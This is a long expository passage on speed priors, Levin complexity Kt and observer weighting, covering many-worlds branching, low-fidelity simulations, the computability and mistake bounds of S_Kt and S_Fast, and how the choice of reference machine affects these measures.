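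Our evidence of this kind is weak. A double-slit experiment with one particle is easy to simulate, since a grid of a million points takes about a million numbers. Even the 64-qubit circuit adds almost nothing to the world's running time. Also, BQP and BPP concern how running time grows as problems get larger without limit, so a fast simulation of every experiment performed so far would be compatible with BQP and BPP being equal or different.

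The fourth scenario is about the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which every possible outcome of a measurement happens in some branch. A device in the simulation produces random bits, and for each bit the computer replaces every simulation with two, one for each value. After N bits there are 2^N simulations, and the computer has to advance all of them before any receives another bit. Every copy of the person therefore runs exponentially slowly, and Leake concludes that existing is evidence against many worlds.

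Her friends replied that each copy may have only 1/2^N of the weight, but there are 2^N copies, so the total stays the same. She answered that step N still happens about 2^N units of computing time in the future. Which side is right depends on how fast weight falls with time. If it falls as 1/t, her friends are right, because the copies at each step have a combined weight of about 0.69, however large N is. With the inverse-square weights that Leake prefers, the combined weight halves with every new bit, so her answer is correct.

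S_Kt agrees with Leake about this program, but it also offers an alternative. A program can read the outcomes from its input and compute only one branch. For N = 100, the extra costs in bits are:

| Program | One history | All 2^100 histories together |
|---|---|---|
| Computes every branch, then selects one | about 201 | about 101 |
| Reads 100 outcomes and computes one branch | about 107 | about 7 |

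Under M, the two programs have equal weight. S_Kt favours the single-branch program by about 94 bits, and the gap grows with every further outcome. But each of the 2^100 histories has its own program, and all of them have some weight. Schmidhuber describes many worlds this way: no world really splits, and different programs print the same output for a while and then differ. The time penalty therefore counts against computing the branches together much more than against their existence. The single-branch program only works for branches that no longer interfere with one another, because a program has to compute interfering branches together to get the right result.

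### Approximated worlds and Boltzmann brains

Leake also considers solving the problem by accepting that our weight really is exponentially small. But a simulation in the Game of Life could generate every possible brain state one after another and eventually produce hers. That copy of her would also have an exponentially small weight, because it comes exponentially late, so she should consider the absurd possibility that she is the copy about as likely as the ordinary one.

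Treating Lloyd's 10^90 bits of matter as qubits and simulating them exactly by brute force on a classical machine would take roughly 2^(10^90) steps, which adds about 10^90 bits to Kt. Printing Finney's lifetime of sensory input adds only about 10^18 bits. So a program that prints your whole life has far more weight under S_Kt than one that computes the full quantum universe this way.

Neither program is likely to be the best. A classical approximation with a single history might carry about the same penalty as the standing example, plus one bit for each random outcome that affected the experience. The commenter who expected a speed prior to approximate everything except your brain saw this as a Boltzmann-brain problem. A Boltzmann brain forms by chance out of disordered matter, with memories of a past that never happened.

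Brains of that kind, with no world around them, gain little weight from a penalty on computing time, for the same reason that printing a rich experience outright gains little. A brain in a crudely computed world is a more serious candidate for gaining weight. It has a real past and its memories are roughly right, but the stars it sees may be little more than points of light.

The two cases raise a similar difficulty. Quantum mechanics is the reason for thinking that an exact world would be slow to compute, and people learned it from laboratory instruments. If the program only approximates those instruments, their readings are poor evidence for the physics that made approximation seem necessary. Careful measurements are evidence against a world too crude to get them right, but not against a program that fills in the details whenever somebody looks. Such a program needs instructions for recognising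 when somebody is looking, which make it longer.

Measuring worlds by observer-moments per unit of computing time strengthens the preference for crude worlds. A supporter of this measure argued that it doesn't penalize quantum worlds, because the number of observer-moments in them grows exponentially along with their computing time. He admitted it would heavily favour low-fidelity simulations, but was not sure this counted against it.

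A rough calculation shows how heavily the measure favours a simulation of human brains in crude surroundings over a simulation of the whole universe. If simulating a brain takes 10^16 steps per second and humans are the only observers, simulating the 10^11 or so people who have ever lived, for two billion seconds each, would take about 2 × 10^36 steps. The whole universe would take 10^120. If the crude surroundings added few steps, the brain simulation would produce about 5 × 10^83 times as many observer-moments per step. Even if the measure also penalised program length, the crude world's program could be about 278 bits longer than the universe's before it lost this advantage.

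### Simulations inside simulations

A low-fidelity world might also have been built by somebody inside another world. Schmidhuber considers an observer who builds a machine that runs FAST and so simulates every computable universe, including some whose observers do the same. If the outer computer reaches step n of the observer's universe in a time proportional to n, the observer's machine runs its simulations as fast as the outer computer would, up to a constant factor. Each level therefore need not run exponentially slower than the one above it, and whoever runs our universe would have no great advantage over programmers inside it.

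The constant can be enormous. Lloyd's 10^120 operations over the age of the universe average about 2 × 10^102 per second, while a large supercomputer performs about 10^18, so a simulation on the supercomputer would run slower by a factor of about 2^280. To simulate a universe like ours up to its present age, the outer world would have to last 2^280 times as long as it has so far, which adds 280 bits under Kt. Programmers who turned most of their universe into a computer could greatly reduce this slowdown.

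A small simulation adds almost nothing to the time penalty, but it may also add little to any observer's weight. Suppose a supercomputer spends two weeks simulating a simple world with a 500-bit program that runs for 2^80 steps, and a 100-bit bridge finds an observer there. Running the program directly and applying the bridge gives a Kt total of 500 + 100 + 80 = 680 bits. Reaching the same observer through the outer world, with a 300-bit address, takes 1,699 bits. The supercomputer therefore contributes about one part in 2^1,019 of the observer's weight, so switching it off would barely change that weight.

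The result is different for a simulation with a long program, such as a scan of a particular person's brain. If the scan has 10^15 bits and no shorter description, a program that runs it directly gets negligible weight by comparison, and nearly all the simulated person's weight comes through the outer world. Something similar could happen with the approximations in a low-fidelity world. If good instructions for approximating a brain take 5,000 bits, a program that contains them has a penalty of at least 5,000 bits. A 300-bit world that runs for 2^300 steps until its inhabitants discover the same instructions has a penalty of only 600 bits, 300 for length and 300 for running time, plus the bits needed to find the inhabitants' computer. An observer could then be more likely to live in the inhabitants' simulation than in a program that contains the approximation from the start.

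The time charge offers little reassurance to people who wonder whether they are simulated copies of their own ancestors. The original and the copies belong to the same world program, so under joint charging they differ only in their bridges and in how late they appear. Copies made when the universe is 1,000 times older each lose about ten bits. But if a bridge can reach any of a million copies with an address as short as the original's, the copies together gain about 20 bits, which gives them roughly 1,000 times the original's weight.

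## What computability buys and what it costs

So far, we have calculated weights for only a few programs, whose lengths and running times we assumed. A prior adds up the weights of every program that prints an experience, including programs nobody has thought of. A computer can calculate this total for the speed priors, but not for M.

The prior is computable only in the sense that, for any string x and any relative error we choose, such as one per cent, some procedure gives a number within that error of the prior's value, and we can work out in advance a limit on how long it takes. No computer can finish adding up the weights of the programs that print x, because there are infinitely many of them.

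The procedure runs FAST, a schedule that doubles every program's allotted steps with each phase, and adds up the weights of the programs that print x. It also tracks an upper bound on the weight it has not yet found, and stops when that bound is below one per cent of the total so far.

After k phases, the missing weight under S_Fast is at most 2^(−k). For S_Kt, Filan and colleagues can guarantee only that it is at most 2/(k+1), because there are so many long programs. There are 2^(k+1) strings of k+1 bits, and if each were a program that printed x as soon as the machine had read it, their total weight would be 1/(k+1). S_Fast counts the length of each program twice, which makes the weight of these same programs negligible.

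In an earlier example, program A had 20 bits and ran for 2^30 steps, while program B had 30 bits and ran for 2^10. If no other program adds much weight, we can compute S_Fast to within one per cent after 75 phases, or about 2^82 steps. S_Kt needs about 220 trillion phases for the same accuracy, and each phase takes more than twice as long as the one before, so it takes about 2 to the power of 220 trillion steps.

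In general, the time needed to approximate either prior depends on how small its value is. Every string of n bits has a program that contains it, so the value can't fall much below 2^(−n) under S_Kt or 2^(−2n) under S_Fast. Filan and colleagues conclude that approximating S_Fast takes at most exponential time in n, and approximating S_Kt at most doubly exponential time (n is in the exponent of an exponent).

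Both limits drop if x is the beginning of a sequence that some program p prints in polynomial time. The weight of p then keeps the prior's value from becoming very small, so computing S_Fast takes only polynomial time and computing S_Kt takes exponential time. Predicting the next digit also requires the value of the wrong continuation. That value can't be very small either, because a program can run p for n digits and then print the other digit, which takes about 2 log n extra bits. But the polynomial bound for S_Fast includes a factor of 2^(2|p|), which is about 10^60 for a program of 100 bits.

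### Why no fast approximation exists

Filan and colleagues also proved that no polynomial-time procedure can approximate either speed prior. To simplify their argument slightly, suppose that one could approximate S_Kt to within ten per cent. We could then build a sequence one digit at a time, always adding whichever digit gives the sequence the lower approximate weight. Each digit would cut the true weight to at most 55 per cent of its previous value, so after n digits it would be at most 0.55^n. But this method is itself a polynomial-time program. If it has 500 bits and prints n digits in n³ steps, it alone contributes 2^(−500)/n³ to the sequence's weight. After 1,000 digits, the weight would have to be at least 2^(−530) and at most 2^(−862), which is impossible.

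The same argument rules out a fast approximation of S_Fast, although the contradiction appears about 200 digits later. A larger relative error only delays it further, as long as the error is below 100 per cent.

The argument also explains why no time limit is long enough to compute M. If any procedure could always approximate M to within ten per cent, however slowly, the 500-bit program would give the sequence a weight of at least 2^(−500) forever, which contradicts the upper bound of 0.55^n after 580 digits. Filan and colleagues point out that each of these priors predicts every sequence in some class of computable sequences, so no procedure in that class can compute the prior. M predicts all computable sequences and is therefore incomputable.

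Approximating the speed prior S_Kt provably takes more than polynomial time and at most doubly exponential time, and Filan and colleagues did not know how to narrow this range.

### How many mistakes the priors make

This prior is hard to compute, but we can bound the number of mistakes it makes in prediction. Suppose we always predict the digit with the higher weight. Whenever we are wrong, the true digit had at most half the weight of the string so far, so every mistake at least halves the weight. The weight can't fall below that of any program that prints the data, so the number of mistakes is at most that program's total cost in bits.

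If a 100-bit program prints n digits in n² steps, a predictor makes at most 100 mistakes on the first million digits using M, 140 using S_Kt and 240 using S_Fast. Filan and colleagues proved that, for both speed priors, this maximum grows only with the logarithm of n for every deterministic sequence that a program can compute in polynomial time.

The limit also applies to finite experiences. In the standing example, a search bridge finds an observer in a 1,000-bit world, for a total of 1,499 bits under Kt. Predicting that observer's experience with S_Kt would produce at most 1,499 wrong digits, out of about eight million if the experience is a megabyte. The limit is 1,100 under M and 2,599 under S_Fast. These predictions don't require identifying the right bridge, because all the programs contribute to them.

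Random sequences are harder, because even somebody who knows the true probabilities makes mistakes. Filan and colleagues compare the total loss of a predictor that uses S_Kt with the loss L of an informed predictor that knows the source. Each prediction loses between zero and one point, depending on the prediction and the outcome. On average,

extra loss ≤ 2D + 2√(L × D)

Here D is the expected natural logarithm of the ratio of the source's probability for the data to S_Kt's. If a polynomial-time procedure can calculate the source's probabilities to within a constant factor, D grows at most as log n. The extra loss is then at most of order √(n log n), since L is at most n. For M, the corresponding D doesn't grow with n, so the extra loss is at most of order √n.

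If a coin lands heads 90 per cent of the time, the informed predictor always predicts heads and makes about 100,000 mistakes in a million tosses. A 100-bit description of the source and 2^44 steps of computation would give a D of roughly 100. With D at 100, S_Kt makes at most about 6,500 more mistakes than the informed predictor.

No comparable result exists for S_Fast. Schmidhuber (2002) derived loss bounds for it, but only for data that come from a prior of the same kind. The method that works for S_Kt fails because S_Fast also double-counts the bits that encode random outcomes. D can then grow in proportion to n, which makes the bound useless. Filan and colleagues suspected in 2016 that S_Fast lacks the same guarantee, and nobody seems to have settled the matter since.

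A rough calculation supports their suspicion. Doubling the charge for each outcome squares the odds, so S_Fast would treat the coin's odds of 9 to 1 as about 81 to 1. This does no harm if we only count mistakes, because heads is still the best guess. But suppose wrongly saying heads loses one point and wrongly saying tails loses 0.05. The informed predictor says tails and loses an average of 0.045 points per toss. At odds of 81 to 1, heads would look better, so S_Fast would say heads and lose an average of 0.1. Its extra loss would grow in proportion to the number of tosses.

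### Reaching the standing example's best program

Computability guarantees that a search for the best explanation of an experience will end. For the standing example, here is roughly how long various calculations would take, assuming that the search bridge's program supplies most of the weight:

| Calculation | Steps |
|---|---|
| Run the world program once | 2^399 |
| Run FAST until it reaches the best program | 2^1,511 |
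| Approximate S_Fast to within one per cent | 2^2,618 |
| Approximate S_Kt to within one per cent | 2^(2^1,507) |

The second figure comes from adding up the steps in FAST's first 1,499 phases. The history of the world has only 2^399 steps, so no observer inside it could carry out the search. The world would have to last about 2^1,112 times as long, and all of it would have to be a computer running FAST. Quantum computers can reduce some searches to the square root of the number of steps, but even that would be about 2^755 steps here.

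The same holds for any world program. FAST takes more than 2^length times as long to reach a program as the program takes to run, so observers can't use FAST to find their own world's program before that world ends.

A shorter search can still rule out some explanations. A supercomputer that performs 10^18 steps per second could finish 77 phases of FAST in a year. If no program had printed the experience by then, the experience's Kt would be above 77. Using every step in the world's history would raise this bound to 389, but FAST would still not have tried any program as long as the world's 1,000-bit program.

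Comparing two bridges we already have is a much smaller task. As in earlier sections, it needs only their lengths and running times. Under M the lengths are enough, so M's incomputability doesn't interfere. We do have to know that both programs print the experience, and if we can't establish that by reasoning, we have to run them. Waiting then helps only under a speed prior, where a program that has printed nothing after t steps can have a weight of at most 2^(−length)/t.

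We also can't tell which of two observers has more weight by comparing two bridges. Each known bridge gives only a minimum for its observer's total weight, and an undiscovered program could raise either total. With a speed prior, an exhaustive search could in principle rule out such programs. In practice, the observers would have to rely on the best programs they can think of under either kind of prior.

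### What happens to symmetry of information

Penalizing running time can also lose us symmetry of information. Under K, this property let us split the best program into a world and a bridge, but *Asymmetry and Complexity of Nondeterministic Computations* (Goldberg, Hu and colleagues, 2026) cites a proof by Detlef Ronneburger that it fails for Kt.

Exhaustive search gives a simple example. Let x be the first string of 1,000 bits that FAST has not printed by the end of phase 999. A short program can find x by running those phases, which takes about 2^1,010 steps, so Kt(x) is a little above 1,000. Let y be the string found by the same search when every program can also read x. Even given x, the Kt of y is about 1,000. But one program can run both searches in turn, which only doubles the time and so adds one bit to Kt. The pair therefore has a Kt of little more than 1,000, although Kt(x) and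 the Kt of y given x add up to more than 2,000.

For the same reason, a slow bridge added almost nothing to the total when the world and bridge were scored together. Under Kt, a world's score plus its bridge's score can therefore be much higher than the score of the best single program for both.

### How hard Kt is to compute

There may be a faster way to find the Kt of an experience than searching through programs. The obvious way to decide whether Kt(x) is at most some number s is to run FAST for s phases, which takes exponential time. As of October 2026, Goldberg and colleagues list it as a long-standing open problem to prove that no polynomial-time method exists. The strongest lower bound that anybody seems to have proved is far weaker. Brandt (2024), in *Lower Bounds for Levin–Kolmogorov Complexity*, shows that no algorithm can decide the question in time proportional to the length n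 of x, or in time proportional to n² on a machine with random access to its memory. For a megabyte, n² is about 70 trillion steps, which a large supercomputer performs in less than a thousandth of a second.

S_Kt is provably hard to approximate, while Kt might be easy. The proof for S_Kt relies on the two possible next digits sharing the weight of the string so far. Kt depends only on the best program for each string, so x followed by 0 and x followed by 1 may both have nearly the same Kt as x. Always adding the digit with the higher Kt therefore doesn't have to raise Kt at every step, and the proof's contradiction doesn't arise for Kt.

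Researchers have had more success with variants of Kt. In one of them, rKt, the program may use random bits and must print the string with probability at least two thirds. Igor Oliveira proved in 2019 that no randomized algorithm can compute rKt in polynomial time. He showed that such an algorithm would give a fast method for learning any small circuit from examples. By an earlier theorem, if a method this fast exists, some problem that a randomized algorithm can solve in exponential time is too hard for small circuits. This is a contradiction, because small circuits can reduce every problem of that kind to computing rKt, which the assumed algorithm makes easy.

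Goldberg, Hu and colleagues proved the stronger result that even a program that can guess needs exponential time if it must confirm both when a string's complexity is below a limit and when it is above that limit.

Even a fast method for computing Kt might not help an observer much. It would give the experience's Kt as 1,499 but not the program, so the observer would still not know the world or the bridge. An algorithm that determines whether a short description exists does not automatically find one.

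Prediction has a similar obstacle. According to Goldberg and colleagues, Shuichi Hirahara and Mikito Nanashima recently proved that anyone who could efficiently estimate K^t, the length of the shortest program that produces a string within a fixed time limit, could also efficiently predict any sequence from an efficient random source. Such a predictor would break modern cryptography, which relies on functions that are easy to compute and hard to reverse. For example, a cipher can stretch a secret 256-bit key into a million digits that look random. If the cipher's program is short, S_Kt would predict those digits with only a few hundred mistakes, so anyone who could compute S_Kt quickly could break the cipher.

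### How hard minimum circuit size is to compute

Every circuit finishes computing, because each gate acts only once. We can therefore always find the smallest circuit for an experience by trying all circuits in order of size, without a time limit. But a search through circuits with 50 inputs and 1,000 gates might have to try up to 2^17,000 of them, because each takes up to about 17,000 bits to describe by the earlier formula.

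The general task is the minimum circuit size problem: given the full table of a function and a number s, decide whether some circuit with at most s gates computes the function. It is in NP, the class of problems whose positive answers are easy to check, because anyone can test a proposed circuit against the table. Jackman (2026) writes in *XOR-SE in PTIME* that whether the problem is NP-complete, meaning as hard as anything in NP, has been a major open question for at least 75 years.

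Most of the evidence suggests that computing minimum circuit size is hard. Murray and Williams (2017) write in *On the (Non) NP-Hardness of Computing Circuit Complexity* that a polynomial-time algorithm for it would mean that there are no pseudorandom functions, which cryptographers depend on. In *SAT Reduces to the Minimum Circuit Size Problem with a Random Oracle*, Ilango gives what he considers the strongest evidence yet that the problem is NP-complete, though in a setting where programs can query a random function. Goldberg, Juvekar and Kabanets (2026) show that a related problem is NP-hard if two unproven assumptions hold, one about cryptography and one about the lengths of logical proofs.

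Other evidence depends on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which holds that finding values that satisfy a logical formula, a standard problem in NP, takes exponential time. *ETH-Hardness of Learning Monotone Circuits and Approximating Their Size* (2026) relies on it for results about circuits without NOT gates. In October 2026 OpenAI published a manuscript produced by its AI with a proof that the hypothesis is false. According to Engadget's *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics*, the company has asked experts, including the scientists who proposed the hypothesis, to examine and explain the result. If the hypothesis is false, results that depend on it do not establish that a problem is hard, though the problem may still be hard.

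AI may also have produced a new lower bound on circuit size. According to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem*, Or Zamir and Ryan Williams think the argument in a November 2026 OpenAI preprint about matrix multiplication implies that a circuit checking a list of length n for duplicates needs at least about n × (log n)^a gates, for some positive constant a. Specialists still have to reconstruct and check that step. Earlier lower bounds for comparable problems grew only in proportion to n, like the bound of about 2N gates for a selector that reads one of N places. Even the new bound would be only slightly larger, so a proof that some real experience needs an enormous circuit is still far away.

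On 23 November, OpenAI and Anthropic published separate proofs that VP differs from VNP, an algebraic counterpart of the statement that P differs from NP. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) notes that these proofs don't settle P versus NP, but reports that Scott Aaronson now thinks a proof that P differs from NP may not be far off. Even that proof wouldn't establish that finding the smallest circuit is hard unless someone also showed that the problem is NP-complete.

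## Dependence on the reference machine

The value of Kt depends on the reference machine, the universal computer on which we measure program lengths and running times. The earlier sections could mostly ignore this dependence because switching machines changes the length of an object's shortest program by at most a constant. When we also penalize running time, switching machines adds a change that can grow with the running time.

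### The invariance theorem

Suppose U and V are both universal machines. V can simulate any computer, so some fixed string of b bits, an interpreter, makes V treat everything that follows as a program for U. If p prints x on U, the interpreter followed by p prints x on V. Therefore

K_V(x) ≤ K_U(x) + b

In the same way, K_U(x) ≤ K_V(x) + a, where a is the length of an interpreter for V that runs on U. Neither a nor b depends on x. This is the invariance theorem. It also applies to the universal prior M, whose value on V is at least 2^(−b) times and at most 2^a times its value on U.

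The ratio between the probabilities that two versions of M assign to a string stays within the same bounds, however long the string. In *Realism about the external world* (2026), the philosopher Kelvin McQueen and the physicist Markus Müller point out how strong this is by contrasting it with the case of a fair coin and a slightly biased one. If the biased coin lands heads 51 per cent of the time, a run of n heads is 1.02^n times as likely as with the fair coin, and this ratio grows without limit as n increases.

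Researchers therefore rarely worry about the constant. According to Müller (2024), in *Algorithmic idealism*, they care about how complexity grows with other quantities, such as the length of a string, and not about its value. Prediction is also fairly insensitive to the choice of machine, since changing the machine changes the number of errors in predicting a computable sequence only by a constant (Leike and Hutter, 2015, *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*). But for a short sequence and any finite continuation, we can choose a machine that predicts that continuation, as *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) notes.

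The constant can be enormous. Müller's *Stationary Algorithmic Probability* takes a string s of a million coin flips and an ordinary machine, U_nice, on which s almost certainly has no short program. It then defines a second machine, U_bad, which prints s if its first input bit is 0 and otherwise runs U_nice on the rest of the input. U_bad is universal and needs only one extra bit to simulate U_nice, but U_nice needs about a million bits to simulate U_bad because the interpreter has to contain s. As a result, s has weight about 2^(−1,000,000) on U_nice and more than one half on U_bad.

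### Why a constant matters for a location

The same construction works for observers. Suppose a machine has the 300-bit address of one observer built in and uses it whenever the bridge starts with a 0. That observer's bridge now takes one bit, and everyone else's takes one bit more than before. For any Joe in Carlsmith's row of numbered rooms, including the one in room 1,000,000, some universal machine gives that Joe the shortest address.

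The order of two observers can change on a new machine because it may have short programs that are not translations of the old ones. Translation alone doesn't change the order of two known programs, because it adds the same b-bit interpreter to both. If one observer's experience has a K 200 bits lower than another's on U, its lead on V is at least 200 − (a + b) bits. Even a very compact interpreter often takes a few hundred bits, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that a 200-bit lead survives. Many leads are smaller than that, such as the 19-bit lead of Joe in room 1 over Joe in the last room.

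The constant normally matters less as data accumulate, but it still matters for locating an observer because the length of an address doesn't grow with the experience. Suppose two observers have identical experiences for many years, and then one sees red and the other sees blue. Until then, every program that finds one of them fits the data as well as the corresponding program for the other. The data therefore don't change the odds between the two, and the probability of seeing red still depends on the machine even after a terabyte of experience. This is consistent with the bound on errors, since a wrong guess about the colour is only one error.

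Leike and Hutter found a similar problem in AIXI, a theoretical agent that uses a universal prior over environments to choose the actions with the highest expected reward. They take any computable policy, such as always doing nothing, and add a hypothesis to the prior. Under this hypothesis, the original prior's predictions hold while the agent follows the policy, but the reward drops to zero forever once the agent deviates. An agent that follows the policy never sees evidence against the hypothesis, so it keeps following the policy unless it expects almost no reward from doing so.

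A machine with this "dogmatic" prior need not be unusual. If the agent follows the prescribed policy whenever it expects a reward above 0.001 on a scale from zero to one, the dogmatic machine can simulate the original with only ten extra bits. Leike and Hutter show that, in a task that rewards predicting bits correctly, such a prior can hold AIXI to a policy that gets a third of the bits right, while random guessing would get half.

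An agent can reduce the damage by exploring. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks a hypothesis at random, weighted by current probability, and acts for a while as if it were true. Exploring does not help the two observers with identical experiences, because any experiment gives both of them the same result until their experiences diverge.

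### Simulation overhead

For Kt, we also need to know how much an interpreter slows a program down. Suppose V takes at most h(t) steps to simulate t steps of U. If p is the best program for x on U and takes t steps, then

Kt_V(x) ≤ |p| + b + log h(t)

The increase over Kt on U is at most b + log(h(t)/t). The b bits are the old constant, and the logarithm is the simulation overhead. For the standing example's world, which takes 2^399 steps, the overhead is:

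| Time to simulate t steps | Bits added for 2^399 steps |
|---|---|
| 1,000 × t | 10 |
| t log t | 9 |
| t² | 399 |
| 2^t | about 2^399 |

A Turing machine with two work tapes can simulate t steps of a machine with any fixed number of tapes in time of order t log t. With a single tape, the time can grow as t², because the head may have to run back and forth between distant parts of the tape. The last row represents exponential overhead, as in the best known general classical simulations of quantum computers. That row's bound is so high that printing any experience that fits inside the universe would have a lower total, so the bound is uninformative.

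Under S_Kt, a translated program's weight changes from 2^(−|p|)/t to 2^(−|p|−b)/h(t). If h(t) is t², the new machine penalizes the original steps by 1/t² instead of 1/t. Choosing a machine can therefore have the same effect as choosing between these penalties, which earlier looked like a separate decision.

The earlier programs A (20 bits and 2^30 steps) and B (30 bits and 2^10 steps) show how this affects a ranking. If a slower machine squares both running times, A's Kt value rises from 50 to 80 and B's from 40 to 50, leaving aside the interpreter, which adds the same amount to both. If a faster machine reduces each running time to its square root, both values are 35. Under M, A has the same ten-bit advantage in all three cases.

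### Two assumptions about overhead

Schmidhuber addresses the problem in one sentence. He writes that if GUESS, the coin-tossing version of his speed prior, produced our universe on some machine, the true distribution is not essentially different from the one we would calculate with our own machine. Filan and colleagues make the weaker assumption that the reference machine can simulate every other machine with only polynomial overhead.

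Schmidhuber's remark is right if each machine slows the other down by at most a constant factor c. The weights under S_Fast then differ by at most a factor of about 2^(2b) × c for any string, since S_Fast counts the interpreter's length twice. If simulating t steps takes t log t steps, the additional factor is only about 400 for a world of 2^399 steps, though it grows without limit as computations get longer. If it takes t² steps, the additional factor for the same world is about 10^120, so the choice of machine matters.

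His forecast for the universe's lifetime changes too. If the machine that runs the universe needs t² steps to do what ours does in t, the universe needs about a million times as much computation to last 1,024 times as long as it has so far. The upper bound on the probability that it lasts that long then falls from one in 1,024 to about one in a million.

Polynomial overhead is enough for Filan and colleagues because their theorems are about sequences that a program can compute in polynomial time, and squaring a polynomial gives another polynomial. In the earlier example of a 100-bit program that prints n digits in n² steps, a machine that squares the running time raises the limit on S_Kt's mistakes in the first million digits from 140 to 180, plus the length of the interpreter, but the limit still grows only with the logarithm of n. Ordinary Turing machines can simulate each other with polynomial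 overhead, but nobody knows how to simulate a quantum computer that efficiently on a classical machine.

Even polynomial overhead between reference machines can change which program has most of the weight in the long run. Suppose one program prints n digits in about n steps on a two-tape machine but needs n² steps on a single-tape machine, while a second program needs n^1.5 steps on either. Under the speed priors, the faster program provably ends up with far more weight than the slower one, so the first program eventually dominates on two tapes and the second on one. The two programs print the same digits, so they make the same predictions. But if they simulate different worlds, the choice of machine determines which of those worlds the observer probably lives in.

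### Changing the gates

We can convert a circuit to a different set of gates without an interpreter by replacing each old gate with a small group of new ones. For example, we can build any circuit from NAND gates alone, which output 0 only when both inputs are 1. An AND gate takes two NAND gates, and an XOR gate, which outputs 1 when its inputs differ, takes four.

If each gate adds one bit to the penalty, translating a circuit gate by gate into NAND multiplies the exponent of its weight. Each XOR gate becomes four NAND gates, so a circuit of s XOR gates goes from a weight of 2^(−s) to 2^(−4s). Each AND gate becomes only two. Suppose one circuit has 1,000 XOR gates and another has 1,500 AND gates. When both kinds of gate are available, the first circuit's penalty is 500 bits smaller. After the translation, the first has 4,000 gates and the second has 3,000, so the first circuit's penalty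 is 1,000 bits larger.

Only sixteen functions of two bits exist, so switching between ordinary gate sets changes circuit size by a small factor, whereas an interpreter can have any length. A lookup table of 2 × 10^13 gates therefore still has far more weight than a simulated world of 10^120. When the penalty is the logarithm of size, multiplying the number of gates by four adds only two bits to it.

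The choice of gates matters more when two bridges are closer in size. With N = 2^300 candidates, a selector that takes the address as input needs about 2N gates, and a search that halves the candidates needs about 3N. At one bit per gate, the selector's penalty is about 2^300 bits smaller. If we also allow a three-input gate that uses one input to choose between the other two, both bridges can make all their choices with about N of these gates. The difference then falls to about 2^32 bits, which comes from the gates in the search's 300 tests. A bridge with a fixed address is only a wire, so its penalty is zero with any set of gates.

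### What survives in the standing example

Under joint charging, the search bridge's lead over the full address is robust. Here are the totals in bits for three machines, ignoring the interpreter, which adds the same number of bits to each program:

| Time on the new machine | Address | Search | Address, part of the world |
|---|---|---|---|
| t | 1,699 | 1,499 | 1,450 |
| t log t | 1,708 | 1,508 | 1,457 |
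| t² | 2,098 | 1,898 | 1,600 |

Both programs that compute the whole world spend almost all their time doing so, so any polynomial overhead adds almost the same number of bits to each, and the search stays 200 bits ahead. But if the overhead were exponential, with every step of the original doubling the time on the new machine, the search's additional 2^320 steps would add 2^320 bits and put the address far ahead.

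The address that computes only 2^150 steps of the world gains from a slower machine. Squaring the running times increases its lead over the search from 49 bits to 298. In general, if running times change from t to t^k, the lead is 249k − 200 bits, so the two programs tie when k is about 0.8. On a machine that takes only the square root of each running time, the search leads by about 76 bits. Whether computing only part of the world is an advantage therefore depends on the machine, even among machines that can simulate one another in polynomial time.

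Separate charging makes the bridge's own running time important, and with it the layout of the machine's memory. On a tape, the head has to pass about 2^300 places to reach the address, so the charge for the address bridge's time rises from the 9 bits of a random-access machine to 300. The search loses nothing, because it visits the candidates in order anyway. If the memory is a square or a cube instead of a line, the distance to a typical place is about 2^150 or 2^100 steps. Assuming that the world still takes 2^399 steps to compute, the totals are roughly:

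| Memory | Address | Exhaustive search | Search by halving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random access | 1,708 | 1,819 | 1,527 |
| Three-dimensional | 1,799 | 1,819 | 1,600 |
| Two-dimensional | 1,849 | 1,819 | 1,650 |
| Tape | 1,999 | 1,819 | 1,799 |

The address has a total 111 bits lower than the exhaustive search with random access, but 180 bits higher on a tape. Their order reverses between three dimensions and two. The search that halves the candidates with each test has the lowest total throughout, but on a tape the long moves between tests remove nearly all its advantage over the exhaustive search.

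### Machines that simulate each other cheaply

A natural way to exclude machines like U_bad is to admit only machines that can simulate one another with short interpreters. Leike and Hutter object that we would still have to choose a machine on which to measure the interpreters. An interpreter that is short on U may be long on V.

The limit also has to be strict to exclude the dogmatic machine, which needs only ten bits to simulate the original. The original also needs only a short interpreter to simulate the dogmatic machine if the policy is as simple as doing nothing. A limit on each pair of neighbours doesn't give a natural group either. If each machine in a chain of 100 needs ten bits to simulate the next, the first may need nearly 1,000 bits to simulate the last, so which machines are admitted depends on the starting machine.

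We could also require that no machine slow another down by more than a constant factor. Schmidhuber's remark would then be true of every machine we admitted, but random-access machines and single-tape machines would be in separate groups, and the requirement gives no reason to prefer one group to the other. Allowing polynomial overhead would put them back in the same group, but the disagreement about the address would return.

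### A machine that resembles physics

Physics seems to offer a less arbitrary standard. Signals in our world take time to travel through three dimensions, and the "realizable-speed" priors for circuits build this delay into the measure. On a machine with a three-dimensional memory, the address in the last table would have a 20-bit advantage over the exhaustive search.

Building known physics into the reference machine is circular, because we learned physics from experience and are supposed to use the prior to infer which world that experience supports. If we build our 1,000-bit world into the machine, a few bits are enough to run it, so its prior weight rises by a factor of almost 2^1,000. We would then count the same observations twice, once in choosing the machine and again as evidence for that world. A quantum reference machine would remove the speed prior's prediction that large quantum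 computers fail, but choosing it because quantum computers succeed would be circular in the same way. Müller also rejects privileging one model of computation. In his theory, we can choose to describe an algorithm with a Turing machine or a cellular automaton, and we have no reason to expect the world to resemble either.

Someone who already accepts our physics and only wants to compare observers within it can avoid the circularity. But the laws of physics don't determine where the coordinates start, and a machine that counts from the Earth gives us much shorter addresses than one that counts from a distant galaxy.

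*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* suggests using what we know as data instead of building it into the reference machine. We could put all our scientific knowledge in front of the observations, so that the string is long and the predictions are mostly independent of the machine. This also avoids counting the evidence twice. The method helps with predicting an eclipse, but it doesn't help an observer decide which of two identical observers they are, because both have the same knowledge in front of the same observations.

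### Averaging over machines

Müller tried to weight reference machines by how easily other machines can simulate them. In his example, U_bad simulates U_nice easily, but U_nice simulates U_bad only with great difficulty. Perhaps unnatural machines are hard to simulate in general. If so, we could give them little weight and average M over all machines.

He defined a random walk to find the weights. After a universal computer reads one bit, it treats the rest of its input as some computer would, possibly a different one. The walk moves to that computer if it is universal. If both values of the bit lead to universal computers, the walk moves to either with equal probability. It gets from U_bad to U_nice in one step, but would need about a million particular bits to get back. If the fraction of time the walk spent at each computer settled to a fixed value, that value would be the computer's weight.

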